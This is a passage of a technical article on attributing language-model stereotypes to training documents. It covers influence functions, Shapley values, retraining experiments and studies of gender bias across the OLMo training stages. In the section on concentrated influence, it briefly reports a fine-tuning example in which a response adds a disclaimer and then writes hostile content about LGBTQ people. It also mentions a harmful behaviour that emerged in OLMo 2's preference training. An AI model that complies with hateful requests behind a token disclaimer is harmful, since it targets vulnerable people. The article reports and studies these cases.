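Rescaling doesn't help with the engineer corpus. Each sentence provides only a thousandth of the curvature, so the correction multiplies its score by 1.001, and the scores of the 600 sentences still sum to 0.12. Correcting each score separately doesn't account for the curvature lost when all 600 sentences are removed together. Rubinstein and Hopkins also compared their estimate with the more accurate Newton step, which recalculates the curvature for the whole group. Their bound on the difference grows with the square of the number of examples removed and with how much the examples overlap. In the engineer corpus, the bound applies only when at most 499 sentences are removed.

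Overlap matters because a group of documents can be a tiny part of the corpus and still be most of the relevant text. If the 1,000 engineer sentences were part of a corpus of a billion documents, 600 of them would be less than a millionth of the corpus. Removing those 600 could still shift the model's pronouns for engineers from 80% "he" to an even split, and the sum of their scores could understate the effect by more than half. Adding scores whenever the removed documents are a small fraction of the corpus would therefore be unreliable for stereotypes about a rarely mentioned group or profession.

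The method in *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what the engineer corpus requires. It subtracts the removed group's share of the curvature before estimating how far the parameters move. Apart from a small stabilising term, this gives exactly 0.30 for the 600 sentences. Because the members of a group can have conflicting effects, the method also divides the group into clusters whose members have similar effects and adjusts the weight of each cluster.

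Adding up scores can hide such differences. A newspaper with 400 "he" sentences and 100 "she" sentences about engineers would have a total score of zero, the same as a cookery book that never mentions engineers. Here the total correctly predicts the effect of removing the whole newspaper, since 80% of the remaining sentences would still use "he". But it doesn't show that removing only the newspaper's "he" sentences would lower the bias by 0.13.

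In tests on three image datasets, Choi and colleagues found that summed scores tended to be less accurate for groups whose members had more varied effects. Their own estimates were more accurate than the sums. However, they measured accuracy against a model that responds to a group's removal while staying close to its original parameters and outputs, not against a fully retrained model. The results are good evidence that the method improves on the linear approximation, but weaker evidence about what retraining would do.

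Additivity remains a standard assumption in work on language models. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) states it explicitly and notes that methods based on gradients or text similarity rely on it implicitly. The *STRIDE* method learns how training on various subsets changes a model's outputs, and part of its training objective rewards additive effects. The method also assumes that only a small fraction of the corpus matters for any one prediction. That may be reasonable for a fact that appears in a few documents, but it poorly describes 800 sentences with equal effects.

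### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, guarantees that the contributions sum to a chosen total. It was devised to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants, and Data Shapley applies it to training examples. Imagine building the corpus one document at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording how much the bias changes. A document's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

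Shapley value of z = average over all orders of (bias with z and the documents before it − bias with only the documents before it)

Whatever order the documents are added in, the changes in bias sum to the difference between the model's bias with all the documents and its bias with none. Each document's average change across all orders must therefore sum to the same difference. Game theorists call this property efficiency. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* notes that it belongs to a set of axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies.

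The calculation for the engineer corpus assumes that a model trained on no text uses "he" and "she" equally and so has zero bias. A "he" sentence that comes first raises the share of "he" from 0.5 to 1. At any later position t, it raises the share by 0.2002/t on average. Averaged over all 1,000 positions, each "he" sentence contributes about +0.0018 and each "she" sentence about −0.0057.

| | One "he" sentence | One "she" sentence | 600 "he" sentences | All 1,000 sentences |
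|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | +0.0002 | −0.0008 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | +0.0018 | −0.0057 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Actual effect on the bias | +0.0002 | −0.0008 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values sum to the whole bias, as they should, but they predict everything else in the table poorly. They overstate the effect of removing one "he" sentence ninefold. For 600 "he" sentences they sum to 1.08, which is more than the bias can fall, since its minimum is −0.50. They attribute 480% of the bias to the 800 "he" sentences and −380% to the "she" sentences.

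The Shapley values are so large because they include each sentence's effect in very small corpora. About half of a "he" sentence's value comes from the 1% of orders that place it among the first ten sentences. A developer with a corpus of 1,000 documents has little reason to care about the effect a sentence would have in a corpus of ten.

The sum of the Shapley values also depends on the bias of a model that has seen no text. If an untrained model wrote "he" 60% of the time, its bias would be 0.10 and the values would sum to 0.20. If it wrote "he" 80% of the time, they would sum to zero, as the leave-one-out effects do. Researchers have to choose this starting point, and their choice changes both the total and every document's value.

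### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists arrived at the same method when they wanted to divide the cases of a disease among several risk factors without counting any case twice. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller introduced the average attributable fraction, which is the additional share of cases that removing a risk factor would prevent, averaged over every order in which the factors could be removed.

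This is the Shapley value with risk factors in place of documents and cases of disease in place of bias. *A Game‐Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology* makes the connection to game theory explicit. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality of a disease* proves that another measure, the equal attribution index, also equals the Shapley value. A more recent guide to the calculations, *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024), describes average fractions as a way to divide the joint fraction for a group of risk factors.

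Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. They estimated that removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of cases. High blood pressure had the largest average fraction, at 23.0%, followed by physical inactivity at 19.5%, and the ten fractions sum to 88.6% apart from rounding. The ordinary attributable fraction, not the 23.0%, estimates the share of strokes that eliminating high blood pressure alone would prevent.

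Shapley values are much more practical for classes of documents than for single documents. Ferguson and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly 3.6 million orders in which ten risk factors can be removed, and they suggest using at least 1,000. For the 1,000 documents in the engineer corpus, 1,000 orders would require a million training runs if one couldn't use the symmetry between the sentences. Ten classes of documents have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer could train a small model on every one.

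### What a consistent total is good for

Even exact Shapley values for classes can't predict the effect of a removal, as the earlier examples of the two similar newspapers and the two kinds of text about voltage show. Either newspaper alone produces the whole bias, while the bias in the voltage example needs both kinds of text. Suppose the bias is 0.30 in both cases.

| | Bias with only one class | Bias with both classes | Effect of removing one class | Shapley value of each class |
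|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar newspapers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two kinds of text about voltage | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but removing one class has no effect in the first and eliminates the bias in the second. Because Shapley values average over the orders in which the classes can be added, a developer can't use them to tell which case applies.

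A consistent total is more useful for dividing a payment. If two companies had each supplied one kind of text about voltage and owed compensation for a loss, each would pay half under Shapley values. The payments would cover the loss exactly, and companies whose texts played the same role would pay the same amount. These are good properties for a compensation rule, but retraining can't show that Shapley values are the right way to divide the payment.

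Another option is to report the interaction separately instead of dividing it. *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways* (Chen and Lee, 2018) describes weights for causes of disease that sum to 100% because the joint effects of exposures get their own share. The method assumes that no exposure prevents the disease, so its percentages don't carry over to a corpus where "she" sentences reduce the bias, but the interaction can still be reported separately. In the table, the interaction is the bias with both classes minus the sum of the biases with each class alone. It is −0.30 for the newspapers, which duplicate each other, and +0.30 for the texts about voltage, which produce the bias only together.

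When there are only a few classes, a developer can report these interactions alongside the separate effects without losing information. This quickly becomes impossible for single documents, since even the engineer corpus has 499,500 pairs of sentences. To find out what deleting a set of documents would do, a developer is better off estimating the effect of the set as a whole, and retraining without it if the decision matters enough.

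## Whether attribution finds the right documents in language models

A document's effect on stereotyping is useful to a developer only if someone can measure or predict it. This is easy for the engineer corpus, because the model has a single parameter and training always gives the same result. It is harder for a neural language model, which has millions or billions of parameters and comes out different each time it is trained on the same text. Brunet and colleagues made accurate predictions for GloVe, but they relied on a shortcut that doesn't work for language models.

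### Training noise

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the variation between training runs by treating training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. It defines a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that document in the training data.

Suppose a developer trains many neural networks on the engineer corpus, and the networks write "he" 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. Removing one "he" sentence lowers the average by 0.02 percentage points, a fiftieth of that standard deviation. To detect this effect at two standard errors, the developer would need 20,000 runs with the sentence and 20,000 without it. Removing 600 "he" sentences lowers the average by 30 percentage points, which the developer could detect with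 one run on each version of the corpus.

Earlier researchers had reported that influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond that very noisy training should produce a low correlation even if the method is sound. They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. When they removed single training examples and retrained once, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more training runs, approaching 90% with hundreds of runs per removal.

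Those predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every step of training and takes more computation than an influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the two methods agree after long enough training, except in directions where the loss is flat. The experiment is good evidence that a single example can have a real average effect that noise hides. It is weaker evidence of how many runs a language model would need to detect such an effect, since one document among a billion has a far smaller effect than one example in a small dataset.

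Removing an example can also change the spread of outcomes without changing the average much. In one demonstration, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average output only modestly but made outputs far more variable. They also ranked random subsets of two datasets by how much removing each one changed the average, and then by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets for one dataset and 11% for the other. This could matter for stereotyping because developers usually train a large model only once. Some documents might make an unusually biased model more likely without changing the average bias, and a score based on averages would miss them.

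### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 training runs

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. LoRIF is a method for calculating influence scores that saves storage by compressing the gradient of each training example. Li and colleagues picked 50 of the passages at random before calculating any scores. With each of 50 random seeds, they then trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs.

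Within each repetition, all 51 models started from the same parameters and saw the passages in the same order, which should reduce the noise. Li and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the loss on 487 test passages. For each test passage, they compared the actual ranking of the 50 removals with the predicted one. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on.

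These correlations are well above zero, so the scores contain information about single passages, but they are much too low to support a confident claim about any one passage. Noise left in the measured effects probably explains some of the shortfall, since the concrete experiment needed hundreds of runs rather than 50. But the test was easier than a realistic one in one important respect, because each passage made up about 0.1% of the training text.

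### A test where the right documents are known

Retraining shows how much a document matters, but not whether it is related to the behaviour in question. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew beforehand which training text should rank highest. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and moved every sentence they could find with that property into a separate set. They then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without that set. If only the first model learned the pattern, the separated sentences had presumably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

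The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the models used the GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium architecture. To check whether a model had learned a pattern, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Removing the relevant text worked well for most of the grammar. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

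Sindlinger and colleagues then compared three influence methods, which differ in how they handle the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it separately for each layer. They also tested BM25, a standard keyword search. Each method ranked about five million sentences by how much more they supported the correct test sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows the results for the models trained on the most text.

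| Property | Example of a correct test sentence | Highest share of the top ten with the property, any influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
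| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. These results support using the Hessian, but no method was reliable across all the properties.

A highly ranked sentence can be relevant even if it has no reflexive pronoun. The top ten for "The boy hurt himself" could include "The boy hurt his knee", which also pairs "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the highly ranked sentences without reflexives were related to the pattern in similar ways. Reflexive sentences made up a larger share of the top results for models trained on less text, so larger training sets may let a model draw on more indirect evidence.

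Facts were harder to remove by filtering the corpus. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one half. In the Wikipedia model, this lowered accuracy on the facts that the corpus supported only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got about 660 of these facts right. Without the most obvious sources, the filtered model still got about 60% of those right. It failed on the other 261 but got about 160 right that the full model had missed.

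For the facts that did depend on the removed text, only 19% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A high score can therefore reflect a technical choice in the method as well as the document's content.

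The experiment used one training run for each model and corpus, so some of the differences between the full and filtered models may be noise.

### Why stereotyping may not fit this test

The test needs a property found in specific examples and a filter that can separate text with that property from the rest. Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammatical patterns that seemed likely to meet both conditions, but still found that interactions among examples played a considerable role.

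They did not test bias, but their evaluation would probably be a poor fit for a stereotype learned from proportions. A filter could easily separate the 800 "he" sentences in the engineer corpus, and a model trained without them would stop preferring "he". An attribution method would then score 100% for listing any ten of those sentences, even though it missed the "she" sentences, on which the bias also depends. Keyword search would also score 100%, without measuring how much any sentence matters.

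Bias that a model learns indirectly would be even harder to test this way. In the example of the texts about voltage, no sentence links engineers to men, so there is no obvious set of documents to remove. So many facts survived filtering, which suggests that this kind of indirect learning is common, although some of the surviving answers may have been lucky guesses.

Explicit stereotypes are better suited to attribution because a claim such as "women make bad scientists" appears in particular sentences, many of which a filter could find. The results for facts are probably the closest guide to how well attribution would work for these stereotypes, and they are not encouraging. The poor result for reflexive pronouns is also relevant, since choosing between "himself" and "herself" requires a model to connect a noun with a gender.

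### Different methods pick different documents

If attribution methods measured the same thing accurately, they would largely agree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by training seven base models further on each of five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity scores from a separate model, or overlapping words. For each of the 35 models, Schoenegger and Roth compared the scores that the methods gave to 1,000 documents.

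Methods agreed moderately on the ranking if they were of the same type, but little otherwise. The correlation between gradient methods and methods based on text similarity was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tried to predict which of two documents one method would rank higher from the scores of another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their predictions were right more than 75% of the time only when both methods were of the same type. Even that figure may overstate how well the methods agree, because the prediction rule could reverse the order of the scores for a given test example if that fitted better.

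Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and a method based on shared words isn't designed to estimate the effect of retraining. Li and colleagues provide some evidence about which methods find influential text. They retrieved training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters, then trained it for one more step on those examples to see whether the response in question became more likely. An AI judge rated examples with similar representations in the model as more relevant than those chosen by LoGRA (2.83 versus 2.49 on a five-point scale). But training on them raised the probability of the response by only 0.14%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA's examples. So the text that looks most related to a behaviour is often not the text that affects it most.

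Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame a supplier's documents for a stereotype could try all 12 methods and publish only the ranking that best supports its accusation. Naming the method before seeing its results would make this harder.

### Scores for regions of the corpus

One response to noisy document scores is to average them over groups of documents. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They sorted web documents into 576 regions, each combining one of 24 topics, such as literature, with one of 24 formats, such as customer support. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, 5.7 million in total, and used TrackStar to score every document's influence on four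 sets of multiple-choice questions. They then averaged the scores within each region.

If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the random error a hundred times smaller, but it doesn't remove errors that all the documents in a region share. Matlin and colleagues fixed their regions before looking at the scores, which avoids defining a class by its effect.

SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, drew on different regions from the other three question sets, which covered science and social science. Across the 576 regions, its scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of the other sets, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Much of this difference came from one region, customer support pages about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and accounts for about 44% of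 the variation in its scores. Leaving that region out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other sets to roughly 0.35, which is still well below their correlations with one another.

The pages in that region average 245 words, far fewer than the average document in the sample. TrackStar normally rescales gradients to equal magnitude, which favoured short fragments in the experiments on facts, so the shortness of these pages may explain some of the region's score. If so, averaging would not have corrected the error.

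Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, the kind of reverse training that Isonuma and Titov used. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the documents with the highest influence scores with unlearning random documents from the same topic. They did this for 24 topics with three random seeds, giving 72 pairs for each set of questions. Their summary of the project, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the effect sizes:

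| Questions | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-scoring documents, in percentage points (median) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified useful documents for SocialIQA, but there was little or no effect for the two knowledge tests. On science reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The comparison was also between documents within a topic, so it did not test the regional averages. Testing those would require unlearning a high-scoring region and a low-scoring region and comparing the damage.

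Isonuma and Titov's work supports attribution to coarser units more directly, and its tests include gender-biased text. They found that their unlearning method traced the influence of whole training datasets much more accurately than existing methods did. A version that needs less computation makes the model unlearn the test sentences instead, then checks which training datasets the model has become worse at predicting. This version was more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and batch size, so a developer could get a different result by changing them.

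Coarser units make it harder for a developer to decide which documents to remove, because a single score for all customer support pages about literature doesn't distinguish between those pages.

### Concentrated or diffuse influence

Ranking documents is most useful if a few of them account for most of a behaviour. In GloVe, removing 0.07% of the New York Times training articles reversed the measured bias, though rare words in the test probably made the effect look more concentrated than it was. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

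Li and colleagues report that one of the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B was the most influential for many different test prompts. In it, a user asks for a fictional monologue hostile to LGBTQ people, and the response adds a disclaimer but then complies. These prompts covered other sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse, and a search for similar text did not find the example. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They did not retrain the model without the example, so its actual effect remains uncertain.

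In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues did retrain GPT-2 small. They first ranked 232,585 Wikipedia passages by their influence on each of ten test passages and removed the highest-ranked ones. After retraining, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

| Passages removed | Share of the corpus | Rise in perplexity | Rise per 1,000 additional passages |
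|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.06% | 0.87 | 6.8 |
| 2,325 | 1% | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 23,258 | 10% | 7.87 | 0.24 |
| 58,146 | 25% | 13.11 | 0.15 |

The top 128 passages each had, on average, about 45 times the effect of a passage in the last group removed. But together they account for only 7% of the rise in perplexity from removing a quarter of the corpus, and thousands of weaker passages account for the rest. The effect may be somewhat more concentrated in the top passages than this, because the models trained on less text also went through fewer training steps, which probably raised their perplexity.

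Other evidence suggests that influence is spread across many documents. Vo and colleagues found no single example behind most of the preferences they studied, and most of the facts in the Wikipedia model remained after the sentences that stated them were removed. Matlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which found that answers to knowledge questions depend on relatively few documents, while reasoning draws on a broader range.

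A stereotype such as calling engineers "he" seems likely to come from many documents that each have a small effect. Many documents mention engineers, and the stereotype is measured as an average over many test sentences. A document that strongly affects one of those sentences may hardly affect the others. A stereotype about a small ethnic group could depend on far fewer documents, because a large corpus may contain only a few hundred about that group. The number of documents involved therefore probably varies between stereotypes, but none of these experiments measures it.

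### A direct test on stereotyping

A direct test would rank documents by their influence on a measure of stereotyping, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain the model. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* uses a similar design for a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced into the OLMo 2 models. It emerged in a late stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked the training data for this stage, then either removed the top 30,000 examples or swapped their accepted and rejected answers. After each change, it repeated the stage from the same starting point and compared the rate of harmful responses on 120 new prompts with that of a model retrained on the unmodified data.

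Testing where a stereotype comes from would also require repeating pretraining, which is practical only with a small model and a public corpus. A researcher could rank documents by their estimated effect on the difference in log-probability between "he" and "she" after sentences about various occupations, a measure smooth enough for influence functions. The researcher should then test the retrained models on other occupations and sentences. Otherwise, a ranking could succeed by finding documents that affect a few unusual words, such as "hers" and "astronomy" in the GloVe experiments.

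The choice of comparison groups matters just as much. Removing random documents would show the effect of shrinking the corpus, and replacing the removed text would keep the amount of training the same. A more demanding comparison would remove an equal number of documents found by keyword search, such as those that mention an occupation near the word "he". If removing the documents ranked most influential reduced the bias no more than this did, there would be little reason to compute the ranking. Removing a class of documents chosen in advance, such as obituaries, would show whether selecting a whole class works as well as ranking individual documents.

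The researcher would also need to remove sets of several sizes, for example 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the corpus. If removing the smallest sets eliminated most of the bias, its sources would be concentrated. If the bias fell only gradually as the sets grew, and about as fast as when the keyword search chose the documents, its sources would be diffuse and attributing it to single documents would have little practical value.

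Detecting a change in bias as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about eight runs with the documents and eight without. Testing four kinds of removal at four sizes would then take 128 runs, plus eight on the full corpus. This is far fewer than the 2,550 runs in the leave-one-out test, although each would use much more text. These runs could settle whether the ranked sets cause the stereotyping, but they would not measure the effect of any single document in them.

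## How much of the stereotyping comes from the corpus

In the engineer example, the model copies the proportions in its corpus exactly. A real model may exaggerate them, and later training may move it away from them. Anyone who attributes shares of the bias to documents therefore assumes that it comes from the corpus rather than from the model's design or later training.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on the corpus produces a base model, which can only continue text. Researchers call the later stages post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the base model on example requests and answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. The OLMo models are useful for separating the effects of these stages because the Allen Institute for AI publishes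 their training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

### Gender and occupation in OLMo 7B

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared an early model in the series, OLMo 7B, with its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents that mention it. In the sentences that name the occupation, they counted male words such as "he" and "father", and their female equivalents. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 85%.

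They then gave three versions of the model 23 prompts about each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", and generated more than three million responses. They counted a response as male or female only if all its gendered words were of that gender. They measured bias as the distance between each occupation's gender shares and an even split, averaged over the occupations. The engineer corpus would score 0.30.

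| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share relative to Dolma, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| After SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The more often an occupation appeared with female words in Dolma, the more often the base model described a woman in that job. The correlation was strong for every type of prompt. A base model can only learn who does which job from text, so this is good evidence that the corpus causes the pattern. It is weaker evidence about which documents are responsible, because text that never names an occupation can also affect what a model associates with that occupation.

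The base model also appears to amplify the skew, since it wrote about women less often than the counts in Dolma would suggest. Some of this gap may come from the counting method. "The engineer thanked his wife" adds one male and one female word, so sentences like it make Dolma look more balanced than it is. Discarding mixed responses makes the model look more skewed than it is. If a model chose each gendered word independently and picked a male one 80% of the time, 64% of responses with two such words would be all male and 4% all female, so 94% of the responses that count would be male. This distortion is smaller in real responses, where the gendered words mostly refer to one person, but it could still account for part of the 8.5 points.

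Post-training reversed the direction of the skew. After DPO, the model wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, which gave it a score of 0.25, the same as Dolma's. Women's share rose by 51 points in architecture and engineering, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in repair work, so the jobs most associated with men were still associated with men.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data could explain why the model wrote about women more often after SFT, because the SFT examples were 61% male, which is more balanced than Dolma. This doesn't explain the results for some kinds of work. Repair jobs appeared slightly more often with female words than male ones in the SFT examples (52%), yet after SFT, women appeared in the model's descriptions of these jobs even less often than in Dolma.

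The DPO data explain this better. Both the accepted and the rejected answers favoured men, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so it can push a model towards women even though both sets lean male. The direction of a text's effect can therefore depend on the training stage in which it is used. A stereotypical sentence would probably increase a model's bias if it appeared in the pretraining corpus and reduce it if it appeared as a rejected answer.

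Some of the difference between the base model and the fine-tuned versions could come from the prompts. The base model completed unfinished sentences, while the fine-tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe the profile of a person who works as an engineer".

### The gender of invented workers in OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, as a base model and after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each version wrote short stories about a worker in one of 15 occupations, with or without a university education. In one setting the prompt gave the worker's gender, and in the other the model had to supply it. Each setting produced 9,600 stories.

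When the prompt gave the gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little or no effect on those about women. After each stage of post-training, the stories about women were less varied than those about men by about half a standard deviation.

When the prompt didn't state the worker's gender, a second language model read each story and classified the worker as male, female or neither. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories with a stated gender. Relative to the base model, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn an even split into 76% women. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap substantially, so the evidence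 that post-training as a whole raised the odds is stronger than the evidence that each stage raised them further.

Gadhia and colleagues compared the results with US labour statistics for 2025, which they treated as a reference point rather than a target. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would predict, and the gap widened with each stage. But the odds that the model made a secretary female were still more than 1,000 times the odds for a carpenter. Post-training seems to have raised the share of women across occupations while leaving the differences between occupations largely in place.

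They also searched the SFT data, about 2.1 million examples, for the source of the shift. Female words outnumbered male ones by 2,412,130 to 2,239,724, a surplus of 7.7%. A model that reproduced this ratio would use female words 52% of the time, so the surplus is too small to explain why the odds more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations mostly leaned male, which should have pushed the model toward male words.

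This is a useful warning against inferring a model's bias from word counts, but the SFT data may still be responsible. A few thousand examples in which the answer invents a female character might affect this task far more than millions of pronouns elsewhere. Retraining without those examples would test this in a way that counting words can't. The prompts again differed between the base model and the later versions, so part of the first jump may have nothing to do with the data.

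OLMo 3's base model already favoured women in nearly all of the 84 occupations, whereas OLMo 7B's base model favoured men. This difference could come from the pretraining corpus, but Gadhia and colleagues did not count gendered words in OLMo 3's. It could also come from the prompts. Gadhia and colleagues asked the model to fill in details such as the person's name, gender and ethnicity, while Thaler and colleagues' prompts did not mention gender.

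### Stereotypes added to Wikipedia

Another way to separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model's design is to train models of many designs on the same text. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurred in the corpus. Transformers are the type of neural network used in current language models.

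The training text came from 2018, 2020 and 2024 copies of Wikipedia, with about 1.5 million sentences from each. The researchers added none, a third or all of a set of 1,000 stereotypical sentences written by GPT-4o. The full set made up 0.07% of the text. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral.

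The added sentences raised the n-gram scores by only 0.5% to 1% but had a strong effect on the transformers. In one subset of the transformers, the average score rose from 0.43 with no added sentences to 0.48 with a third of the sentences and 0.52 with all of them. This is direct evidence that a very small class of documents can shift a model's bias. But most of the change brought the scores closer to 0.5, so an unsigned measure would have counted the added stereotypes as an improvement.

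The effect of the 1,000 stereotypical sentences also depended on how much other text the models were trained on. When the researchers mixed them with only 1,000 neutral sentences, the scores stayed low, even though half the text was stereotypical. The scores passed 0.5 only when the models were trained on far more text. Kabir and colleagues conclude that a model must become reasonably good at predicting language before it amplifies social bias. If so, neutral text can contribute to a stereotype by making the model better at learning from the stereotypical text.

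In both kinds of model, the scores were highest for stereotypes about sexual orientation and lowest for those about nationality. The researchers call this amplification, but they compare the categories with one another, not each category's score with its frequency in the corpus, so some of the difference could come from the test sentences.

Among the transformers, neither the number of layers nor the number of attention heads (components that relate words to one another) had a significant effect on scores. Restricting each word's attention to its neighbours brought scores somewhat closer to neutral. The model's design mattered a great deal for n-gram models. With the same documents and counts, models that predicted each word from the previous five had an average score of 0.26 under one rule for handling sequences that never occurred in the corpus and 0.49 under another.

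The year of the Wikipedia copy mattered too. With no added sentences, the average score of the standard transformers was 0.34 for 2018, 0.47 for 2020 and 0.45 for 2024. Three separate samples from the 2020 copy gave similar scores, so sampling is unlikely to explain the difference between years. But the age of the text may not explain it either, because the three sets also seem to have contained different kinds of sentences. The average sentence had 22 words in the 2018 text, 29 in the 2020 text and 15 in the 2024 text.

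Kabir and colleagues conclude that training data plays the dominant role. Their results support this for small transformers, but less so for n-gram models, where the rule for unseen sequences mattered more than the year or the added stereotypes. It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. When they trained versions of GPT-2 with 12 to 14 million parameters, the added sentences had no clear effect, and the average scores were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

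### When post-training adds bias or hides it

Post-training made OLMo write about women more often, but it can also strengthen a stereotype. Reinforcement learning slightly raised Sparrow's bias scores on Winogender and BBQ, with larger increases on BBQ for physical appearance, disability and age. On the harder sentences of Winobias, another test of how models match pronouns to occupations, Sparrow was about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted the stereotype. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports roughly the same gap before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been given a written prompt but no fine-tuning, so the much larger bias on Winobias probably came from pretraining.

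Reinforcement learning can introduce bias through the reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of Winogender sentences that differ only in a gendered expression, so any difference in score must come from that expression. If a reward model scored one version higher, training with it could bias a language model toward that version, whatever the pretraining corpus contained.

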